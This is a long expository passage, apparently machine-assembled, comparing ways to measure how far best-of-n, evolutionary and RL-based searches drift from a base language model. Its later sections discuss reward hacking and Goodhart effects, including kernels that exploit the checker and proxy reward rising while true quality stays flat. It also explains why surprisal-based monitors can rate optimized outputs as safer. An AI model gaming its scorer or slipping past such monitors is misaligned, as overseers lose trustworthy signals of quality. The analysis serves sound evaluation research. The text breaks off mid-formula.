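Errors accumulate in such searches because an early mistake stays in the text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, address this with a sampler called VGB that can delete what it has written. From any unfinished text, VGB can add a block or remove the last one. The relative odds of adding a particular block are its base probability times the scorer's value for the longer text, and those of removing the last block are the scorer's value for the current text. VGB comes as close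 to the target as desired if the scorer is always within a constant factor of the true value and exact for complete texts. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of blocks.

An example from the same paper shows how search can go wrong without backtracking. The base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, the target excludes c, and the scorer overrates texts ending in a by 10%. A search without backtracking then writes 52.4% a's instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, its KL divergence from the target is 1.1 nats. But its divergence from the base model is 407 nats, compared with 405 for the target, so someone monitoring only the drift would hardly notice the error.

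Soft best-of-n also has a tilted target. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the target from the search is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At n = 100, this bound is 0.13 nats for λ = 0.25 but 55 nats for λ = 0.1. The bound therefore weakens as λ falls and selection approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Measuring the distance between distributions is still not routine, even when the target distribution is known. When Rohatgi and colleagues moved from synthetic tasks to real language models, they judged that there were too many possible texts to estimate KL divergence from samples, so they compared simpler features, such as the distribution of output lengths.

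### Evolutionary search: drift through the prompts

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, no selection happens during a model call, so each call is an ordinary sample, with zero divergence from the same model given the same prompt. The total over twenty thousand calls would still be zero nats, even if the last call produced a program that the model would never write from the original task description. All the drift comes from the prompts and the final selection, so the measured drift depends on which prompt defines the base model.

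The natural reference is the original task description, x. For a program y that the model wrote in response to an evolved prompt c, the comparison is

ln p(y | c) − ln p(y | x)

This is the pointwise mutual information between the added context and the program. Tan and colleagues describe using it as a training reward, which favors answers that an expert demonstration makes more likely. Amini and colleagues mention that interpretability researchers use the related KL divergence to measure how much a prompt changes a model's behavior.

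The 300-token kernel has a surprisal of 122 nats under the original prompt. Under an evolved prompt that contains a nearly finished version of the kernel, the surprisal might fall to 20 nats, a difference of 102. The average of this difference over many programs sampled with the evolved prompt is the KL divergence between the model's distributions of answers to the two prompts.

Before any selection, the average difference is only an upper limit on the drift of the search, because different runs create different prompts. It exceeds the drift by the mutual information between prompts and programs, which is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the program. For example, a loop might ask the model for a kernel, paste the kernel into a second prompt and ask for an exact copy. Each copy is almost certain given its prompt, so the difference averages about 122 nats. Yet the copies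 have the same distribution as ordinary samples, so the drift is zero.

The final selection complicates this further, because the returned program is the best of thousands and not a typical answer to its prompt. A modified form of the n-fold argument still applies. Selecting among N calls can make any combination of prompt and program at most N times as likely as it is in a call picked at random from the run. The drift is therefore at most ln N plus the average difference for the returned programs. With 20,000 calls, ln N is 9.9 nats, so if the average difference were 102 nats, the limit would be about 112 nats. A search that returns this one kernel every time has a drift of 122 nats, which is not much higher. The average must also be taken over independent repetitions of the whole search, each of which supplies only one returned program.

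AlphaEvolve's model writes edits, which have no meaning without the parent program, so the comparison has to use the complete program. Several edits can lead to the same program, and p(y | c) is the sum of their probabilities. Using only the edit that the model wrote makes the difference too small. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can make it too large. If a program needs a token that is allowed under the evolved prompt but excluded under the original one, the program's base probability is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. This cannot happen with best-of-n.

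Drift could instead be measured against the same evolutionary loop with its parents and final program chosen at random. This would separate the effect of selection from the effect of showing the model its earlier work. But the random loop's output probabilities are as hard to calculate as the search's, because they are also sums over histories.

### Tool outputs and the missing reference

A coding agent's transcript includes text that no language model wrote. For example, an agent may compile a kernel, read an error message, fix the code and measure its runtime at 412 microseconds. The base model's probability covers only the tokens the model generated, not the output of the compiler or the timer.

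One way to complete the reference distribution is to give the base model the same tools. The tools' probabilities then appear in both the numerator and denominator of the density ratio and cancel. If the agent runs without outside selection, everything else cancels too, so the drift is zero no matter how many rounds of testing the agent ran. Another way is to use the base model's probability of writing the tool outputs itself, but this doesn't measure how far the search has moved. For example, the model's probability for the text "412 microseconds" reflects how well it guesses timings.

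Scoring only the final program under the original prompt avoids the problem of the transcript, but it counts everything the agent learned from its tools as drift, including the correction of a simple compiler error. The definition of KL divergence takes both distributions as given, so it cannot be used to decide which reference is right.

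## The view that drift is the improbability of the output itself

The second view defines drift as the surprisal of a single output under the base model, so a text counts as far from the base model if the base model was very unlikely to write it. This avoids the main obstacle to using KL divergence, because it doesn't require knowing s(y), the probability that the search returns the text.

### One text and one pass through the model

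To calculate surprisal, an engineer runs the prompt and the finished text through the base model in a single forward pass, without sampling, and reads off the probability of each token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study how readily models reproduce their training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the book's exact words, which is a surprisal of 1.9 nats.

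The calculation is the same for a first draft and for a program that took fifteen mutations to reach. It also applies to the program that people will use. Estimating KL divergence, by contrast, takes repeated runs of the search, and an evolutionary search may run only once.

However, surprisal depends on the exact wording, and much of a program's wording is arbitrary. If a kernel has ten variable names, each with five equally likely options, the names add 16 nats without changing what the kernel does. In the *Gatsby* example, two continuations that differed slightly from the book had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of a close match was at least 35.8%. For some other passages, the exact text had zero probability under the sampling settings, but close matches had a combined probability of more than 85%.

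Adding up the probabilities of all the variants is rarely feasible. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens changed. Cooper and colleagues use a beam search to collect the most likely ones, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total and takes about as much compute as generating twenty samples. This works because the variants share most of their tokens, whereas two kernels that perform the same computation may share very few.

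### Averages and windows

A long ordinary kernel can have a higher total surprisal than a short strange one, so Tan and colleagues average surprisal over tokens, as perplexity does, when they score beams. But averaging can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a 500-token kernel averages 1 nat per token, and a search replaces 20 of its tokens with 20 that average 8 nats. The overall average rises only to 1.28 nats.

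A windowed version calculates the average for every run of, say, 20 consecutive tokens and reports the highest, which here is 8. Filters that detect optimized prompts use the same idea. Some of the kernel's 481 overlapping windows will have a high average by chance, so the threshold for a suspicious window has to be higher than for a single passage.

Both versions can miss an unusual decision that leads to ordinary code. If one base sample in fifty takes a shortcut, that choice contributes 3.9 nats of surprisal, perhaps all at one token. Ordinary samples also contain tokens that unlikely, and everything after the decision may be easy to predict.

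### Access to the probabilities

Anyone can calculate surprisal with an open-weight model, but the main commercial interfaces are much more limited. The setting described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* returns log probabilities for tokens the model has just generated, not for text the user supplies. That is enough for best-of-n, where the model wrote the winner in response to the original prompt. In an evolutionary search, the model wrote the final program in response to a later prompt, so the returned probabilities are conditioned on that prompt instead of the original one.

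Even this limited access varies by provider and model. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users have to switch off the models' reasoning to get log probabilities. In March, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* described a request that worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with its smaller version. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, but J_Kvt later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calls to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log probability setting as ignored.

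A deeper problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of the answer given the prompt is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have come first, and one forward pass covers only one of them.

### From one output to a distribution

If a search always returns the same output, its output distribution has zero entropy. KL divergence from the base model is average surprisal minus entropy, so here it equals that output's surprisal, and the first two views give the same number. Best-of-n approaches this case as n grows if only one output has the top score, as in the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues.

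For a random search they can differ widely. Ordinary samples have an average surprisal equal to the base model's entropy, so drift splits into two parts:

KL(search ‖ base) = rise in average surprisal + fall in entropy

A single output gives some evidence about the first part and none about the second.

Suppose the base model writes kernels of 500 tokens, and the surprisal of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats. The variances add, so the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √500 ≈ 27 nats. Best-of-1,000 adds at most 5.9 nats of KL divergence. Even if all 5.9 nats were a rise in surprisal, the rise would be less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An engineer who already knew the base model's average total surprisal would have to repeat the search about 80 times before the rise reached twice its standard error.

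If the score is unrelated to surprisal, the average surprisal does not change and the drift consists entirely of lost entropy. At the other extreme, if the score is surprisal itself and total surprisal is roughly normally distributed, the winner of best-of-1,000 would be about 87 nats above the average, but the KL divergence would still be at most 5.9 nats. Both can be true because improbable texts are so numerous that the search's entropy also rises. One output therefore cannot show how far a random search has drifted.

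### The most probable text is unusual

Measuring drift by surprisal wrongly assumes that ordinary outputs are the probable ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. As *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes, most people would be surprised by that outcome and would expect about 60 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 10²⁸ such sequences, so getting 60 heads in some order is far more likely.

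*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses the same coin to explain the typical set, which contains the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy. A long series of independent draws almost always belongs to this set, and all the set's members have roughly the same probability, according to *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022). For 100 flips, the average surprisal is 67.3 nats with a standard deviation of 2.0. The surprisal of 100 heads is 51.1 nats, about eight standard deviations below the average.

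The table compares four ways of producing 100 flips, with all values in nats. The last one raises the probability of every sequence to the fourth power and rescales, which favors sequences that were already likely.

| Method | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 67.3 | 67.3 | 0 |
| Always the same sequence with 60 heads | 67.3 | 0 | 67.3 |
| Always 100 heads | 51.1 | 0 | 51.1 |
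| Sampling from the fourth power | 57.8 | 44.8 | 13.0 |

The second method has drifted furthest, but nobody could tell that from its surprisal. The last two have drifted while their surprisal has fallen.

Language models are harder to treat this way. *Locally Typical Sampling* points out that the usual definition requires a stationary and ergodic process, roughly one whose long-run statistics are the same over time and in every run, and that a language model able to end its texts is not ergodic. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version without this requirement. It compares the surprisal of each chosen token with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that position. Over a long text, the average difference approaches zero, however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

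Mudireddy and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The surprisal of texts that the models wrote themselves stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. For Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro were several standard deviations above it. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several below it, because the model had memorized them. Yet they estimate that a random sample from Llama would depart from such an excerpt after about 100 tokens, so the model would almost never complete the excerpt, even though it is more predictable than anything the model normally writes.

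### Searches that lower surprisal

Some searches are designed to find probable texts. At each step, standard beam search keeps only the unfinished texts with the highest total probability so far. A text that falls out of this group at any step is dropped, so the search ends up in what Cooper and colleagues describe as a thin region of high probability.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from a sharpened distribution instead:

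p(y | x)^α / Z

With α = 4, their preferred value, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Lowering the sampling temperature differs because it sharpens each token separately, without considering how probable the possible continuations are. Their method builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds based on the sharpened probabilities of the two versions and a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. Making ten attempts per block uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

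This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 49.6% to 74.8% on 500 mathematics problems, without any scorer. The outputs were also more probable per token than ordinary samples, as intended.

After reinforcement learning, the same model's outputs were concentrated at even higher probabilities, although the training rewarded correct answers, not likelihood. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the perplexity of trained models' outputs under the base model lies in the lower part of the range for the base model's own outputs. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), this perplexity keeps falling as training continues.

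*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the token positions where reinforcement learning had changed the model's distribution most. With one training method, only about 5% of the new top choices had a base probability below 1%, and with another almost none did. Training had mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model. A search that rewards correct answers could do the same, and a monitor that checks only for high surprisal would then rate its outputs as safer than ordinary samples.

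### Selecting code by surprisal

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested whether surprisal helps to find fast kernels. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model further trained on kernels, wrote 64 kernels for each of five KernelBench problems in two separate runs, and Barnes discarded the incorrect ones. The most surprising correct kernel was faster than PyTorch in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the least surprising and 59% for a random choice. When Barnes timed the three most surprising kernels and kept the fastest, it was faster than PyTorch in every case. Barnes argues that the model's probabilities reflect how common a piece of code is, and that fast code written for specific hardware is rare.

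The evidence for this is thin. The percentages come from ten cases, and the two selection rules led to different results in only three. All three favored surprisal, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Across all 550 correct kernels, the correlation between log probability and speedup was close to zero. Barnes also sorted the kernels into quarters by surprisal. The second most surprising quarter had the highest success rate, at 81%, and the most surprising had only 47%, though the quarters contain different mixes of problems.

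Barnes then extended the analysis to 20 problems, but log probabilities varied substantially on only nine of them. Eight of those nine allowed a comparison, and the surprising choice won on six. It won on only three of the eleven problems where the kernels had similar probabilities. In another test, on 320 samples, the rank correlation between surprisal and speedup was −0.20. As published, the minus sign means that more surprising kernels tended to be slower, although Barnes interprets it the other way.

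It is also unclear how much of the speedup was real. Barnes's fastest listed kernel ran 860 times as fast as PyTorch, more than twice the speedup from the ReLU shortcut. Rare expert code and a rare exploit can both have high surprisal, pass the checker and run fast, so surprisal cannot be used to distinguish them.

In decompilation, the recovery of source code from a compiled program, more probable outputs did better by contrast. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) compared rules for choosing among 100 candidates without running them. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity was the best rule in three of four settings, and beat random choice by five to eight percentage points. Both findings could be right, because Barnes had already removed the incorrect kernels, and high probability may be a sign that code is correct without indicating how fast it runs. *Decoupled Marginal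 Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also notes that choosing likelier answers can improve accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

### Comparing an output with ordinary samples

Since both high and low surprisal can be unusual, a better measure is the distance from what the base model normally produces. One draws a set of base samples of the same length and kind as the output, and calculates

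(surprisal of the output − average surprisal of the samples) / standard deviation of the samples

If ordinary 500-token kernels average 500 nats with a standard deviation of 27, a kernel at 580 nats is about three standard deviations above average. One at 420 nats is equally unusual in the other direction and might come from a search for likely text.

The outputs being compared have to match in length, because total surprisal depends on length and searches change it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that sharpening favors shorter texts, which have higher total probabilities. But Karan and Du's sharpened answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. The kind of text matters too, since a heavily commented kernel and one without comments can differ in surprisal per token for reasons unrelated to the search.

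Mudireddy and colleagues calculate the expected surprisal from the next-token distributions along the text itself, so their method needs no extra samples. They suggest a threshold of three standard deviations above the expected value, which separated Llama's texts from others at around 1,000 tokens. By their bound, at most one in nine of the model's own texts falls outside three standard deviations, and the true share is probably much smaller. The method's weakness as a measure of drift is that the expected value depends on the text. If a search leads the model into a strange opening after which many continuations are plausible, the expected surprisal rises along with the actual surprisal. Estimating the expected value from samples drawn from the original prompt avoids this problem.

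Neither comparison detects a search that always returns the same ordinary text, like the fixed sequence with 60 heads. Matching can also remove the change that an engineer wants to find. The ReLU shortcut looks normal when compared with other kernels that return their input unchanged. It may stand out among all kernels for the same problem, but perhaps only because it is short. The engineer has to decide in advance which differences count as drift and which to remove by matching, and the base model's probabilities do not determine that choice.

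## The view that drift is the number of ordinary samples the search replaces

On the third view, drift is the number of independent samples from the base model it would take to find something as good as what the search found. This count does not depend on how a text is worded, so it avoids the main problem with surprisal. Estimating it requires only sampling from the base model and scoring the results, but this can take far too many samples when results that good are rare.

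### Optimization power

The idea is older than large language models. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed measuring optimization by how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be without it. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes and the probability of each without optimization, one adds up the probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached, and takes minus the logarithm of the total. Yudkowsky used base two, so the result is in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post that reviews the idea, reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, or 1.4 nats.

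For a language model, the score ranks the outputs and the base model gives their probabilities. Let w be the probability that a base sample scores at least as high as the search's output. The optimization power is then ln(1/w) nats, and the effective sample count is 1/w, the average number of base samples needed to get one that scores that high. If one in a thousand kernels sampled from the base model is at least as fast as the kernel from an evolutionary search, the count is 1,000, regardless of how many model calls the search made.

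Because w covers every text that scores high enough, arbitrary choices such as variable names no longer matter. A kernel can have a surprisal of 122 nats and an effective sample count of only 50, since the model can write an equally fast kernel in very many ways.

### Sampling until a threshold is met

A method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat draws base samples until one reaches a score fixed in advance. Its KL divergence is exactly the natural log of the count, ln(1/w), where w is the fraction of base samples that pass. If one base sample in fifty passes, the divergence is ln 50 nats. The data processing inequality, applied to checking whether an output passes, shows that no other search that always reaches the threshold can have a smaller divergence.

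The sampling run also provides an estimate of the divergence. If the first success comes on trial M, the estimate is the harmonic number of the failed trials:

H(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

The term 1/k enters this sum only if the first k samples all fail, which happens with probability (1 − w)ᵏ. The estimate's average is therefore Σ (1 − w)ᵏ/k, which is the Taylor series of −ln w. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) derives this result from a 1959 theorem and adds that no other function of M is correct on average for every w.

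If the first success comes on trial 1,000, the sum of the first 999 terms is 7.48 nats. The simpler estimate, ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, is too low by about 0.58 nats on average when successes are rare, because taking logarithms shrinks long waits more than short ones. The trial number is a correct estimate of 1/w on average, but exponentiating the sum does not recover it, since e^7.48 is about 1,780 rather than 1,000.

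One run gives only a rough estimate of w. For rare successes, the harmonic estimate has a standard deviation of 1.28 nats, and a first success on trial 1,000 is compatible, at the 95% level, with effective sample counts from about 270 to about 40,000. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) extends the method to runs that continue until the r-th success. If that success comes on trial N, the estimate is H(N−1) − H(r−1). For example, if the tenth success comes on trial 10,000, the estimate is 6.96 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.32.

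With w = 1/100, threshold sampling draws 100 samples on average, the same number as best-of-100. Its output beats a fresh base sample 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, but it drifts 4.6 nats instead of 3.6. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n wins more often for a given divergence, while threshold sampling raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

### What has to match

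An effective sample count means little without a rule for what the base samples have to match, and there are at least three possible rules. Matching a score threshold gives a count of 1/w. The count can also be the n at which best-of-n matches either the search's average score or its KL divergence.

The table applies the rules to two searches. One samples until it finds a kernel in the top 0.1% by speed. The other always returns the same kernel, which has a surprisal of 122 nats and passes a test that one in fifty base samples passes.

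| Rule | Sampling until the top 0.1% | Always the same passing kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Same score threshold | 1,000 | 50 |
| Same average score | about 1,500 to 2,000 | no finite number |
| Same KL divergence, by the best-of-n formula | about 2,700 | about 10⁵³ |

Best-of-1,000 misses the top 0.1% in 37% of runs, so best-of-n needs more than 1,000 draws to match the average score of samples taken only from the top 0.1%. The number depends on the scale of the score. It is 1,999 if the score is a kernel's percentile rank and about 1,530 if the scores follow an exponential distribution. Matching the KL divergence takes still more draws, because the misses also keep best-of-n closer to the base model.

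The rules disagree sharply for the fixed kernel. Best-of-n always has some chance of finding no passing kernel, so no number of samples raises its average score to that of a search that always passes. The fixed search has a KL divergence of 122 nats, nearly all of which comes from repeating one exact text. The resulting count of 10⁵³ samples also relies on the best-of-n formula, which fails for tied scores. Only the threshold rule, which is closest to Yudkowsky's definition, gives a usable number here.

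Even the threshold rule leaves open whether to fix the threshold in advance or read it off the output afterward. Reading it off afterward counts luck as optimization power. If no scores tie, a single base sample, with no selection, averages exactly one nat of optimization power. Best-of-1,000 averages 7.49 nats, although its KL divergence is at most 5.91.

### When no base sample reaches the score

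Searches are most useful when they find outputs the base model almost never writes, but w is hardest to estimate for those outputs. If M base samples all fall short, an engineer can still set an upper limit on w. The chance that all M fall short is (1 − w)ᴹ, which drops below 5% once w exceeds about 3/M. If 10,000 samples all fall short, w is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so the effective sample count is above about 3,300.

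This limit works in one direction only. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample without successes cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A first success does not give a reliable estimate either. According to Cooper and colleagues, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability 0.01 at least once, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 can take 100,000. The harmonic estimate is too low on average if the engineer gives up after a fixed number of trials.

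Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which the rare event is common, and corrects for the change. If the event has some chance of occurring under the new distribution q wherever it can occur under the original p, then

w = average over samples from q of [p(y)/q(y) if y reaches the threshold, otherwise 0]

Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random string of input tokens would make a particular target token the model's top choice for the next token. They used about four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. One version of importance sampling treated each input position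 separately and favored tokens that raised the target's score on average. Another took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where tokens interact more.

They also tested activation extrapolation, which uses the model's internal activations and works even when no sampled input produces the target token. Their main version records the last internal activations for n random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would yield the target token. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the margin by which the target token loses. The n² method was less accurate than importance sampling, and the normal fit was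 barely better than guessing the same value for every target token.

Importance sampling fails when no one can find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Importance sampling would find no input with a given hash, so it would estimate a probability of zero, whereas treating the hash as random gives about the right answer. Activation extrapolation fails when the parts it treats as independent depend on each other. In the experiments, all the methods benefited from a correction fitted to targets with known probabilities, which an engineer would not have for a truly rare kernel. The events were also single tokens, and the randomness came from the inputs, not from sampling a long output.

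Importance sampling could in principle estimate w for evolutionary search by drawing kernels from an evolved prompt and weighting each success by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the evolved one. But the evolved prompt mostly produces variants of one kernel. If the base model has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the same speed in a quite different way, the samples will probably miss it. With a typical weight of e^−102, the estimate of w would be around 10⁻⁴⁴, and the effective sample count would be too high by forty orders of magnitude.

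Extrapolating from pass rates takes less compute. Suppose that one base kernel in ten is twice as fast as PyTorch, one in a hundred is four times as fast, and one in a thousand is eight times as fast. Continuing the pattern gives one in 10,000 for a speedup of sixteen. This estimate is too high if the hardware makes a real speedup of sixteen impossible. It can be too low if the model can use a shortcut like the one in the ReLU kernel, because the frequency of real speedups doesn't indicate how often the model uses the shortcut. A related method splits the task into stages, such as compiling, giving correct results and running fast, and multiplies the pass rates from each stage to the next. It underestimates w if the model can also succeed by a route that skips one of the stages.

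The beam search of Cooper and colleagues returns up to 800 continuations with their exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies among them gives a lower bound on the chance of producing a near-copy. For the *Gatsby* passage, this bound was 71.6%, five times the chance of an exact match. For another passage, it was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 ordinary samples.

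For kernels, the checker would have to test each near-copy, since changing one token can break a program. The total probability of the near-copies that pass is a lower bound on w, which gives an upper limit on the effective sample count. A run of failed ordinary samples gives a lower limit, and the gap between the two limits may be enormous. Beam search discards any text that looks unlikely partway through, so it can miss most or all of the near-copies. It works for memorized passages because nearly all their tokens are predictable. A 50-token text with a total probability of at least 0.001 must average at least 0.87 per token, and it can depart from the model's top choice at most nine times. A newly discovered kernel may not be this predictable, and counting only its near-copies leaves out every fast kernel written in a different way.

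### Dependence on the baseline

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the measure depends on what one takes to be normal. People give little credit for a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. The same issue arises whenever a new language model comes out. If a trick appears in 1 in 1,000 base samples from one model and 1 in 10 from its successor, the effective sample count falls from 1,000 to 10, although the kernel and any harm it can do are the same.

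A more basic objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is that the better someone understands an optimizer, the less surprising its results become, so with complete knowledge nothing would count as optimized. One reply is that the probabilities should describe a world without the optimizer, which knowing about the optimizer does not change. Another commenter thinks that finding these default probabilities is then the whole problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This is less of a problem for a language model, because anyone can sample from the default. But someone still has to choose the prompt, and a prompt that hints at the trick will lower the count.

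The same commenter also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. This is a fair objection to a measure of effort or skill, but it matters less for drift, which concerns how unusual the result is rather than how much effort the search took.

### Blindness to how much better an outcome is

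A ranking doesn't show how far apart two scores are. If 999 of every 1,000 base kernels run no faster than PyTorch, a search result that is 1% faster than PyTorch and one that is 374 times as fast can both have an effective sample count of 1,000. *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to the earlier post, attributes to Alex Altair the reply that optimization should be defined by rankings alone. Using rankings also has a practical advantage. The threshold count stays the same if an engineer replaces the speedup with its logarithm, whereas the count for matching average scores generally changes.

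*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the distances between scores by replacing probability with a share of the average score. It subtracts the worst possible score from every score, then finds what fraction of the base model's average comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the earlier example, the model's kernels are broken 60% of the time, slow 30% and fast 10%. If these outcomes score 0, 1 and 3, the average is 0.6. Fast kernels contribute half of that, so producing one counts as ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats by rank.

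The post rejects this version because it depends on the worst outcome, even one that never happens. Adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative score pushes the measure back toward the value by rank, not toward zero as the post argues. With an impossible score of −1,000, for example, the fast kernel counts as 2.3 nats again. The objection still holds, because an outcome with zero probability should not change the answer.

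The post also discusses John Wentworth's proposal to convert scores into probabilities, so that raising the average score is the same as shortening a coded description of the outcome. The extra bits are then the extra score in different units, so doubling the scale of the score doubles the number of bits.

*Optimisation Measures* sets out six formal requirements for a measure that uses scores. The measure should change smoothly, and it should stay the same when all scores are multiplied by a positive number or when a constant is added to them. It should be zero when the average score equals the base model's, and higher whenever the average is higher. Its value for a random mixture of two searches should be the weighted average of their values. The post proves that only rescaled versions of the average score meet all six, such as the search's gain in average score divided by the difference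 in score between two fixed outcomes. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should reveal something the average score does not. The post treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. It should be zero for ordinary sampling, but it averages one nat. It can also fall as the average score rises. With three equally likely outcomes that score 0, 3 and 4, always getting the 3 counts as 0.41 nats, while an even chance of 0 or 4 counts as 0.55 nats, though its average score is lower. Finally, the measure is not smooth, which causes the most trouble in practice. If a search finds a kernel with a speedup of 2.00 that one base sample in a thousand matches, and another 30% of base samples reach 1.99, a small timing error can reduce the count from 1,000 to about three.

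Scott Garrabrant's proposal in the same post drops the requirement about mixtures. It defines optimization as the smallest KL divergence from the default that achieves an average score at least as high, so changes that do not help do not count. The proposal averages over the default's outputs, which makes the divergence infinite for a search that never fails. Averaging over the search's outputs instead, as is usual for drift, is more useful. The search that returned the same kernel every time then measures ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats instead of 122, because sampling until a kernel passes achieves the same score with that much divergence. This agrees with the threshold count and extends it to searches that succeed only some of the time. However, the measure applies to a distribution of outputs and cannot be used to score a single output.

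None of these proposals covers how to combine successive steps of a search. *Optimisation Measures* names this as the most promising direction for further work. Optimization power adds up if a kernel must pass two independent tests, since two chances of one in ten make one in a hundred, but not if the ranking uses a total score. Suppose a program has two independent parts, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a search brings both scores to 0.9. One base sample in ten does at least as well on a given part, but one in fifty, rather than one in a hundred, has a total of at least 1.8, because a higher score on one part can make up for a lower score on the other.

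## The view that only the gap between score and true quality counts

On the fourth view, distance from the base model is irrelevant as long as true quality rises with the score. A kernel that the base model would never write is acceptable if it computes the correct result and runs faster. Only the gap matters, which is the rise in average score minus the rise in average true quality, both measured from the base model's outputs. Measuring the gap requires a trusted judge of quality, but not token probabilities or estimates of rare events.

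### Measuring the gap directly

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked both the proxy reward and the true reward while training a model for legal reasoning with reinforcement learning. Over about 15,000 scoring calls, the proxy, which rewarded surface features of the answers, rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. KL divergence would have shown that the model had changed, but not whether its answers had improved.

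Checking in advance that a score correlates with quality does not ensure that optimizing the score will improve quality. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward in only one of four simulated environments. But trained agents also gained proxy reward at the expense of true reward where the correlation was clearly positive.

For best-of-n, one set of judged samples covers every n up to the size of the set. Suppose an engineer has N samples, ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N, and writes C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sample with rank k wins in C(k − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of size n. If q_k is its true quality, the average true quality under best-of-n is

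Σ q_k × C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends this estimator because it uses every possible group of n instead of running the search again for each n. For example, if four kernels, in order of rising score, have true qualities of 0, 1, 3 and 1, the estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 1.25, 1.67, 1.5 and 1. Estimated quality therefore peaks at n = 2, although the score keeps rising.

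### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, as a stand-in for true quality. This gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers to everyday instructions against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

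The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, two simple curves fitted the rise in gold score:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

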